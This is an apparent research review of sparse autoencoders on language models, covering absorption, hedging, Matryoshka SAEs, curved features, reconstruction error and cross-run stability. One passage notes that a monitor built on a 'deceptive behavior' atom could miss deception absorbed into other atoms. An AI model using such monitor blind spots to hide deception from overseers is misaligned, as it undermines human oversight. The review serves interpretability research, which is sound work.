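To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new atoms' directions, compared with random directions. They then subtracted the movement in SAEs that had received the same extra training without new units. Hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. One new unit responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old atom that moved most along its direction represented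 the HTML attribute that links to them.

### The wrong number of active atoms

With k = 2, a TopK SAE can reconstruct the example perfectly with either dictionary. With k = 1, an SAE using the true dictionary has to omit a feature whenever both are present, which gives an average error of 0.05, while the merged dictionary still gives zero error. If k is too small, even reconstruction error is lower with the merged atom.

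Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features had random correlations and frequencies falling from 34.5% to 5%. The paper gives the true average number of active features as 11, though those frequencies imply about 10. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with three settings for the average number of active units per input:

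- At 11, the SAE recovered the true features.
- At 5, every atom mixed in correlated features, and those for the most frequent features suffered most.
- At 18, some atoms mixed features, but many were still correct.

At the setting of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true atoms had 4.88. The true dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one on a plot of reconstruction error against sparsity, a common way of comparing SAEs. The paper also proves that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when the setting is too low. In a smaller experiment with an average of two active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true solution but allowed only 1.8 active units. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, adding some of the most correlated feature to each of the other atoms.

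Starting with too many active units seems safer than starting with too few. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started with 20 active units and decreased to 11 during training found the correct atoms, while one that started with 2 and increased to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

Nobody knows the right number of active units for an SAE trained on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number that minimizes the average absolute cosine between atoms, since atoms that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this minimum fell at the true value. On Gemma-2-2B, it coincided with the best results on sparse probing, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active units. The toy model is a favorable case because its true features are all perpendicular. If a network's features have similar directions, the correct dictionary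 could score worse on this measure.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), instead nest small dictionaries inside a large one. Their loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions,

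Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m units and m takes increasing values up to the full size. The first units have to reconstruct activations without help from the later ones, which pushes them toward general features.

In the running example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's unit. If absorption turns this unit off when the child is present, the inner reconstruction misses both features and has an average error of 0.10. Leaving the unit on halves the error to 0.05, so the inner reconstruction error now penalizes absorption. In the paper's test on synthetic nested features, a standard SAE switched off the parent's unit when a child was present, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided this.

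But the inner dictionary is itself a very narrow SAE, so its loss favors hedging. Tilting the parent's atom toward the child lowers the inner error further, to 0.038. Chanin and colleagues therefore give each level its own weight to balance hedging against absorption. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features, while a much larger weight caused hedging and a weight of zero caused absorption.

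They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 units, and ten random starts per setting. SAEs that gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level did better than a standard or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of targeted concept removal. Higher inner weights gave better results on a second removal test, meant to measure much the same thing, and the researchers could not explain why. A single weight cannot always cancel both effects for every feature.

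Matryoshka training also takes more computation because it calculates several reconstructions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that the method does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

Another approach is hierarchical sparse coding, which Chanin and colleagues suggested in 2024. It penalises a child feature more when its parent is inactive. A simple version of the penalty adds |z₂| to the length of the vector (z₁, z₂). When both features are present, the penalty is then 2.41 with the true atoms and 2.83 with the merged atom, so full absorption no longer lowers it. Partial absorption still does, because tilting the child's atom about 17 degrees toward the parent reduces the penalty to 2.30. The researcher must also know or learn which features are parents of which. Feature anchoring also requires some prior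 knowledge of the features.

### Error or another level of detail

One can defend a merged atom as a good description. Because a labrador is a dog, one atom that stands for both conveys the same information as two, and the sparsity penalty favors the shorter description. A merged atom can also be split later. Chanin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first and broke an "Einstein" atom into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". On this view, coarse and fine dictionaries describe the same thing at different levels of detail, and neither is the single correct one.

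Merging is hardest to defend when someone relies on the parent's atom to detect a feature. A monitor that uses an atom for deceptive behavior would miss the kinds of deception that other atoms had absorbed, and the atom's most active examples would not reveal the gap. Merging can also misrepresent how the network works. In the "short" example, the model's spelling of the word depended on the same "starts with S" direction that it uses for other words. This is evidence that the direction is a separate part of the network's computation, at least for spelling, although the dictionary has no separate coefficient for it on that word. A low penalty does not show which description matches the network. Interventions on the shared direction can help, but only for features that a researcher already knows to look for.

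## Whether activations are sparse sums of directions

All the recovery guarantees assume the forward model, x = Dz + ε with a sparse code z. Part of this model holds by construction, because each MLP layer in a transformer adds a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors to the activation. There are usually several times as many neurons as dimensions, so activations contain sums over an overcomplete set of directions. But many neurons are polysemantic, and many can be active at once, so we still need evidence that another set of directions exists, with few active on any input, whose strengths are the properties that the network represents.

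### An argument from classifiers

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-step theoretical argument that activations are sparse sums of directions. It assumes that hidden variables, such as "elephant" and "pink ball", generate an image, which a network turns into an activation. Neither stage is linear. In the image stage, for example, adding photographs of two objects pixel by pixel gives a double exposure rather than a photograph of both objects together. The paper first argues that the two stages combined are linear, because training makes the network undo the nonlinearity of image generation.

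This rests on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 about a network that ends in a linear classifier. In their setup, the hidden variables form a point on a sphere, and the classes correspond to clusters of these points. If the network and its classifier reach the lowest possible classification loss, the activation that feeds the classifier is a linear function of the hidden variables.

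If the variables are also sparse, the second step is to separate them by sparse coding, which recovers them up to order and scale. The third step is to check the result, but nobody knows the true variables of a real network, so Klindt and colleagues propose measuring how interpretable the atoms are. This assumes that a mixture of true features is always less interpretable than the features themselves. In one test they review, people tried to find the word that did not belong in a list, and succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% with sparse ones.

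That assumption is doubtful for related features, since a merged atom such as "labrador" plus "dog" can look perfectly coherent.

The first step has a larger gap because the theorem requires the activation to have as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Shi and colleagues point out that this excludes superposition. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that the theorem assumes dense variables, while sparse coding needs sparse ones. The theorem also covers only the layer that feeds the classifier, but researchers often learn dictionaries from a language model's middle layers.

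If a network first represented all the variables in a wide enough layer and then compressed that layer with a linear map, the compressed activations would still be linear in the variables. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks do this, and Klindt and colleagues list extending it to fewer dimensions as an open problem.

They also tested additivity directly. In a vision transformer, the activation for an image of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of the activations for each object alone. Over ten such examples, this similarity was significantly higher than the baseline, which was the similarity between the two separate activations. The same comparison on raw pixels showed no effect. A component shared by all activations could explain part of the result. Suppose three activations share one component and are otherwise unrelated, and the shared and unshared parts are equally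 long. Any two then have a cosine of 0.5, but the sum of two has a cosine of 0.58 with the third, which is above the baseline even without additivity. The pixel comparison partly guards against this, since photographs also have much in common.

If activations were exact sums of directions for simple features such as "blue" and "triangle", then "a blue triangle and a red square" would have the same activation as "a blue square and a red triangle". A network that distinguishes the two needs something more, such as a feature for "blue triangle". The forward model can include such a feature, but only if combinations of properties also count as features.

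### Features that fill a plane

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need several directions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude, if independent, count as two one-dimensional features, and dog breeds count as many because they are mutually exclusive.

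A uniform distribution on a circle is irreducible. However we rotate the axes, one coordinate determines the absolute value of the other, so the two are not independent. We also can't split off a part that lies on a line, because a line meets the circle in at most two points. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the atoms of the forward model with low-dimensional subspaces. An activation is still a sparse sum, but some of its terms are points in a plane.

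An ordinary dictionary can reconstruct every point on a unit circle exactly, using two perpendicular directions and their opposites as its four atoms. Adding more atoms still lowers the average L1 norm of the coefficients, so the sparsity penalty favors covering the circle with many atoms. More atoms also lower the reconstruction error if each point may use only one.

| Evenly spaced atoms | Average L1 norm, exact reconstruction | Average squared error, one atom per point |
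|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.8% |

The circle does not determine how many atoms to use, and each atom describes only a short arc of it. Someone who inspected the atoms one at a time might conclude that the network has 20 separate features.

Engels and colleagues used this tiling to search for circles. They grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for irreducible shapes. In GPT-2 small they found the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

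Cosine similarity does not always identify the right group of atoms. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B with five types of SAE. Explained variance kept rising as they allowed more atoms, well past the number of dimensions each structure occupied. For colors, days and temperatures, statistics on which atoms fired together identified the groups, but cosine similarity did not.

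### A ring or seven points

A circle in the activations can come from several one-dimensional features rather than a single two-dimensional one. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026), who obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Principal component analysis shows how this can happen. Suppose each month is its own feature, and months closer together in the calendar are more strongly correlated. The two strongest patterns of variation are then a wave with one cycle per year and the same wave shifted by a quarter of a year. Keeping only these two patterns places the months at equal intervals around a circle.

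On questions about adding days or months, replacing only the circular part of an activation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. This shows that the circle affects the models' answers, but either one circular feature or several compressed ones could explain the result.

Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously between the days, with early hours shifting the activation toward the previous day and late hours toward the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. With prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}.", clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation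 between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

They then moved the activation along the ring while the model predicted an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along the direction outside the ring that separated late hours from early ones changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much small changes at layer 2 affected the model's state at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays and higher between them, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outward from the centre like spokes. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters.

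If the weekdays are seven separate points, they are reducible under Engels and colleagues' strict definition, because a line through any two of them misses the other five. They then fit the original forward model as seven mutually exclusive features whose atoms lie in one plane. This works as long as only one day is active at a time, because an equal mixture of Monday and Wednesday would point in the same direction as Tuesday.

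These results are evidence against a continuous weekday ring, but not against curved features in general. Many of the measurements use the activation at the weekday's name, and seven different names make seven clusters likely. Counting may be different, since Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues in which a model represents the number of characters along a curve, which the dictionary's atoms divide into segments.

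### What each encoder assumes

Gupta and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the day mainly changed the activation's position along a spoke. The forward model fits well when strength expresses confidence, but less well when different strengths along one direction stand for different properties. For example, if a strength of 1 means "comma" and a strength of 3 means "full stop", a single atom reconstructs both perfectly but corresponds to neither property.

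Adding atoms does not solve this for a standard SAE. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so along this direction it can respond to everything above 2 or above 0.5, but it cannot respond only to values near 1. A unit that responded to the distance between x and a learned point could isolate the comma.

TopK assumes that every activation needs the same number of atoms, k. With k = 5, a one-dimensional feature and a ten-dimensional one each get five atoms when they occur alone, which is too many for the first and possibly too few for the second. BatchTopK partly avoids this by fixing only the average number of atoms across a batch, so the number can vary between activations.

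*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that SAEs fail to recover concepts because of these two properties: concepts differ in dimension, and a flat boundary may not be able to separate them. It introduces an SAE that allows for both and reports that this SAE reveals previously hidden concepts. The paper argues against a universal SAE. Its argument also makes success with any single type of SAE harder to interpret, because if an encoder can find only concepts with a certain geometry, finding them is weak evidence that the network's other concepts share that geometry.

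### Features with a history

Standard dictionary learning treats activations as unordered samples, but a feature's direction may depend on how long ago the feature occurred. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating one state. If each update multiplies the state by a matrix A, a feature that entered along direction w lies along Aˢw after s steps. A network that must reproduce any of n features after a delay of τ steps must therefore track n(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age.

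In two dimensions, the networks they analysed kept five features when there was no delay, three when the delay was one step, two when it was two steps, and one when it was longer. The forward model still describes each state, but a dictionary would need a separate atom for each age of the same feature, and nothing in the objective links these atoms. Each occurrence of a feature also stays active for several steps, which makes the codes less sparse. Transformers can access activations from earlier words, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

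### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq proposed an example in which every feature has one direction and a linear probe can read each feature, but no dictionary gives the strengths of all the features. In his example, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as furriness and size, and each animal's direction is a combination of these attributes. Some circuits (parts of the network that perform a particular computation) read the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses.

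With animal directions aᵢ and attribute directions bⱼ, the same activation has two exact descriptions:

x = Σ zᵢaᵢ = Σ yⱼbⱼ

The sum over animals has up to 1,000 terms, and the sum over attributes has 50. When the input mentions one elephant, the animal sum has one non-zero coefficient and the attribute sum has up to 50, so a sparse method will learn the animal atoms. Circuits that retrieve facts about elephants are then easy to follow. But a circuit that reads size is connected to all 1,000 animal atoms, and nothing in the dictionary shows that it depends on one simple quantity. With a dictionary of attributes, the size circuit is easy to follow, but a circuit that retrieves facts about elephants is connected to many atoms, and nothing in the dictionary shows that it depends on one animal.

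Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary does not help. The two sums add up to 2x, so the two sets of coefficients cannot both be right. Halving every coefficient restores x, but then a circuit that reads only "elephant" seems to take half its input from the elephant atom and half from the attributes.

The main reply is that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is only a common combination of them, just as "red triangle" combines "red" and "triangle". A model that represents elephants this way cannot distinguish an elephant with all of a rabbit's attributes from a rabbit. A true elephant feature would need its own direction, separate from the attributes, which sparse coding could then recover. Bushnaq answers that circuits still use the elephant direction, and that describing them through 50 attributes would be about as unhelpful as describing them through neurons. He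 also argues that the problem remains even if each animal has an extra random component outside the attribute subspace.

Another suggestion is to mix the two descriptions and write an unusually cute rabbit as "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This description is short, but the coefficient on "cute" measures only the *extra* cuteness, while a circuit that reads the cute direction also receives the rabbit's ordinary cuteness.

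The example is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, since the animal dictionary could be the only sparse one. It challenges the further assumption that the coefficients of a unique dictionary are the quantities the network uses. It is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often real networks work this way. Bushnaq proposes starting from the circuits and finding which directions they read, which is the aim of attribution-based parameter decomposition.

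### What the reconstruction error reveals

An SAE returns a code even if the forward model is wrong, so one useful check is its reconstruction error. If activations were sparse sums of a fixed set of atoms with little noise, a good method's error should almost disappear once the dictionary was large enough and the codes had enough active entries.

Shi and colleagues report a fit that Engels and other co-authors published in 2025 for SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With m atoms, the unexplained share of the variance was approximately

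0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

This gives 31% at 16,384 atoms and 22% at about one million. If the trend continued indefinitely, almost 19% would remain, but that remainder may come from weaknesses of SAEs rather than from the activations themselves.

Curved features alone would not produce such a limit. Covering a p-dimensional surface with one atom per point reduces the squared error roughly like m^(−2/p), which is slow when p is large but still approaches zero. A more likely cause is a dense component, spread over many dimensions and present on most inputs. To test how SAEs behave on such data, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained them on Gaussian noise. The error scaled with the number of atoms to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Based on those exponents alone, ten times as many atoms would reduce the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on the activations.

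The error is partly predictable from the activation. In the 2025 study by Engels and others, a linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the error with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For predictions of the error vector itself, the R² averaged over coordinates was between 0.15 and 0.72. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same words as smaller ones.

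An SAE's error can be predictable for different reasons, so predictability does not identify the cause of the error. If an SAE shrank every activation x by 20%, the error would be 0.2x, which is perfectly predictable from x even though no feature is missing. A missing feature that a linear probe could detect would also make the error predictable, as would a dense component.

To measure how much the error matters, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Engels and others found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error both made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to their length. Samuel Marks and colleagues removed error nodes from their sparse feature circuits and found that the nodes for the main stream of activations between layers were essential to performance. Anthropic's researchers reduced the problem in an 18-layer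 model with transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers. Even with ten million features, 39% of the influence in their attribution graphs, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes.

The share of variance explained is a poor guide to these effects. In one model that Dan Braun and colleagues studied, changing the direction of greatest variance had no effect on the output after the first word. An ordinary SAE still used 593 atoms for that direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two.

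Small components can also have large effects. In another 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's vector that lies along a few directions to which the model's output is sensitive. This part contained 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. Gurnee and colleagues also did not test whether SAEs miss this component, but a dictionary could omit it and still explain more than 90% of the variance.

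## Tests of recovery on real models

Researchers can compare learned atoms with the true features in synthetic data, but they have no list of true features for a real network, so they test for results that recovery would imply. If a method found the network's features and nothing else, a second training run should find the same ones. The dictionary should also do better than one made partly of random numbers, and on a task whose variables are known, it should contain those variables.

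Agreement between runs is necessary for recovery (except for dictionaries with spare atoms) but not sufficient, so passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that always returned the coordinate axes would give the same dictionary on every run. Two ordinary runs can also both learn the merged atom for "labrador" and "dog", because the training objective favors it.

### Agreement between runs

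Atoms have no fixed order, so researchers comparing two dictionaries first pair their atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Researchers then report either the average cosine similarity of the pairs or the share of pairs whose similarity passes a threshold.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 units, on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the units of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by atoms, and counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the units were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 units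 on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these units were hard to describe, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could identify quite reliably which texts activated the unit, yet the unit paired with it in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

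Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 units on layer 8 of the same model. The average absolute cosine of the pairs reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Paired atoms also tended to mean similar things. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, and at 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

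On DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.542 for TopK SAEs over four runs, while Nelson and colleagues found 0.836.

| Study | Model | Atoms | Measure | Result for standard SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of units with the same partner in both pairings, cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Same | 30% |
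| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average absolute cosine | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Average absolute cosine | 0.813 |
| Nelson and colleagues | DINOv2 | 4,096 | Average absolute cosine | 0.836 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Average cosine | 0.542 |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the measures used. If 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.69, which makes the agreement look much higher than 42% does. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match, while the other studies compare only the atoms. Fel and colleagues interpret their average of about 0.5 as a sign that half the concepts survive a new run and half are replaced, but the average would be the same if every atom had turned by 57 degrees.

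The results also depend on the settings used. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of units or the number of active units rises, and grows with longer training. Their SAEs were larger than those in the other studies. Song and colleagues searched over training settings and kept the ones with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is close to the best their method could achieve and may be well above what a typical user would get.

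The two results for DINOv2 are harder to reconcile, since the dictionary with fewer atoms was less stable. Fel and colleagues describe their codes as 90% sparse, which means about 200 active atoms out of 2,000, compared with 40 in Nelson and colleagues' experiment. Nelson and colleagues also initialized each encoder as an approximate inverse of its decoder and added a loss term to prevent dead units. They report that stability depends heavily on such details.

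The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, as did Fel and colleagues (0.710 against 0.542), but Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M.

The studies agree that rare features are less stable. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, atoms that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active atoms. A synthetic experiment suggests one reason. When a dictionary was too small for all the features, the number of atoms it allocated to a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4. A group ten times as common as another therefore got about 25 times as many atoms, which left few for the rare groups.

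Another of their synthetic experiments explains the exception for spare atoms. SAEs with 160 atoms learned from data with 80 true features. When each feature was matched to one atom, the average cosine with the truth was 0.95. The average between runs was only 0.77, but it included the 80 atoms that no feature needed. If the useful atoms agreed at about 0.95 between runs, the spare ones must have agreed at about 0.59. Low agreement therefore shows that the full list of atoms is unreliable, but not that every atom on it is wrong. Atoms that recur across runs are better candidates than those that don't.

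### Agreement that comes from the method

It is possible to make runs agree by giving them less freedom. Fel and colleagues build every atom from the data:

D = WC + Λ

The atoms are the rows of D. The rows of C are 32,000 typical activations, found by k-means clustering and then held fixed. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to one, so each row of WC lies in the convex hull of these points. Λ lets the atoms lie slightly outside it. This "relaxed archetypal" SAE raised stability on DINOv2 from 0.542 to 0.927 and explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary TopK SAE (89.3% against 89.5%).

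But the constraint can make runs agree even when they haven't recovered the true dictionary. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so each atom starts as the cluster centre with the same index. If all four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its SAEs all used the same random seed, so a study that matched atoms between neighbouring layers probably found more agreement than independent runs would have given.

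The archetypal atoms also lie closer together. The highest cosine between two of them was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. Their stable rank, which measures how evenly they spread over the available directions, was 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK. A single direction therefore accounts for about 17% of the archetypal atoms' total squared length, but only 0.7% for TopK. When atoms are this close together, even badly matched pairs have fairly high cosines.

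### Dictionaries of different sizes

Patrick Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), where "canonical" means unique, complete and indivisible. They inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar units that were already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete because it lacked information they carried.

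They also trained a second SAE on the larger dictionary's atoms, as in the "Einstein" experiment. Many of the atoms broke up into combinations of more general directions, which often resembled atoms from a smaller SAE.

These results show that a larger SAE does not simply add missing features and leave the old ones intact. A correct dictionary could still exist, because an atom that breaks up into parts may still be a feature of the network. For example, a network may need a "blue triangle" feature even if its direction lies close to the sum of "blue" and "triangle". Comparing dictionaries cannot show whether the network uses the whole or the parts in its computation. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

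### Stable atoms with unstable codes

All these comparisons use only the atoms. Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes, and call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs give almost the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign.

Two SAEs that learn the same dictionary can still give the same activation different codes. Suppose a dictionary has four atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and two atoms may be active at once. The activation (3, 3) has the exact codes (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, √5, √5). Two SAEs could learn this dictionary, with one encoder always using the first pair of atoms and the other always using the second. Their reconstructions would be identical, but their codes would share no active atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist for any number of active atoms k ≥ 2. They construct the dictionary for this purpose, so the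 theorem does not show how common the problem is in practice.

Their positive result uses their weaker version of the restricted isometry property. This version requires the usual inequality, with constant δ, only for codes whose active atoms all lie in the union S of two observed codes' supports. The example in the plane fails this condition because the two supports together contain four atoms in two dimensions.

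Suppose two SAEs satisfy this condition with δ below 1, and that three further conditions hold:

- For every atom, some two observed supports have only that atom in common, and any two atoms also occur in supports that do not overlap.
- The strengths on each support vary enough to fill a region of positive volume.
- The reconstruction error is below a certain limit on every activation.

If the activations are also bounded in length and each code is the best least-squares fit on its support, the two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, and the differences shrink to zero as the error does. The proof is a version of the intersection argument, in which low error forces each subspace in one SAE to lie close to a subspace in the other. Nelson and colleagues later checked the proof with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics, and found that their original assumption about varied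 strengths was too weak. The second condition above is the corrected assumption.

The limit on the error is strict. It is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the strengths are. In the best case the atoms in S are exactly perpendicular, so δ = 0 and α = 1. For activations of length one, ζ is then at most about 1. With k = 40, the error may be no more than 0.7% of the activation's length. The most accurate SAE in the paper's experiments on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to about 38% of the length. The theorem therefore explains what would make SAEs stable, but it gives no guarantee for the ones that Nelson and colleagues trained.

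It also concerns the learned codes, not the network's features. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", the true dictionary violates the first condition, because any two supports that contain "labrador" also share "dog". But the merged dictionary that absorption produces may well meet all the conditions, and the theorem would then guarantee that every run meeting them finds the same wrong atom.

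### How the encoder shapes the dictionary

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three steps. First, they allowed signed codes, keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values. Next, they added a penalty that pushes the atoms in each observed support toward being perpendicular. Finally, they replaced the single pass through the encoder with five, each of which computes

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

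where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule and S is here a learned matrix that lets the encoder correct its previous estimate, much as ISTA does.

Each version was tested on synthetic activations with 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Code overlap in the table is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

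| Version | Synthetic: atom similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed codes, penalty and five passes | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

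On synthetic data, most of the rise in atom similarity from 0.606 to 0.999 came from signed codes. They helped partly because they matched the data, in which feature strengths were negative half of the time. An SAE with non-negative codes would need two atoms for each feature, or 8,192 in all, and it had only 4,096. The five-pass encoder accounted for the rest of the rise and was essential for recovering the codes.

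On Pythia-160M, signed codes again helped, raising the code overlap from 0.398 to 0.631. With 40 active atoms in each run, that means about 31 shared atoms instead of 23. Some of this gain may come from how the runs are compared. Ordinary TopK dictionaries often contain opposed atoms, d and −d. If the pairing ignores signs, it can match d in one run with −d in the other, and those two never fire on the same input. On DINOv2, signed codes barely changed the overlap (0.519 to 0.524).

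The five-pass encoder had the opposite effect on real activations. It gave the lowest error, but both the atoms and the codes agreed less between runs than with ordinary TopK. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training settles into different solutions from different starting points. That is plausible, but the results could equally well arise because the activations are not sums of 40 atoms from a fixed list. In that case there may be many good approximations, and a more flexible encoder may be able to reach more of them.

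The penalty itself worked as intended. Nelson and colleagues took the 80 atoms that responded most strongly to an input and computed how far the eigenvalues of their matrix of dot products were from 1. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the average squared deviation from 0.183 to 0.114. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would be about 0.103, so the penalized atoms were nearly as well separated as random ones. But even random directions have a δ of about 0.75, because the condition depends on the largest deviation rather than the average.

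Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the main bottleneck, after they froze trained dictionaries and found that a better encoder helped little. Nelson and colleagues similarly replaced the encoder, using orthogonal matching pursuit to compute new codes. With the synthetic dictionary learned from signed codes, this raised code overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the encoder was clearly the bottleneck there. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398.

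Swapping the encoder after training also doesn't reveal how the old encoder affected the atoms, because they were trained to fit its codes. The last two rows of the table differ only in the encoder, but atom similarity rises from 0.933 to 0.999 on synthetic data and falls from 0.858 to 0.797 on Pythia-160M. In a harder synthetic test with clustered feature directions, it rose from 0.843 to 0.932. A poor encoder may therefore produce a poor dictionary, and attributing a failure to one or the other makes sense only when the dictionary is already fixed.

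### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an interpretable atom is evidence that the method has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word embeddings, and a third used the models as they were before training.

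A language model described 100 units from each SAE, then used each description to judge which marked words in a text activated the unit. Its scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially for the larger models, and reconstruction measures were often similar too. The scores dropped to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

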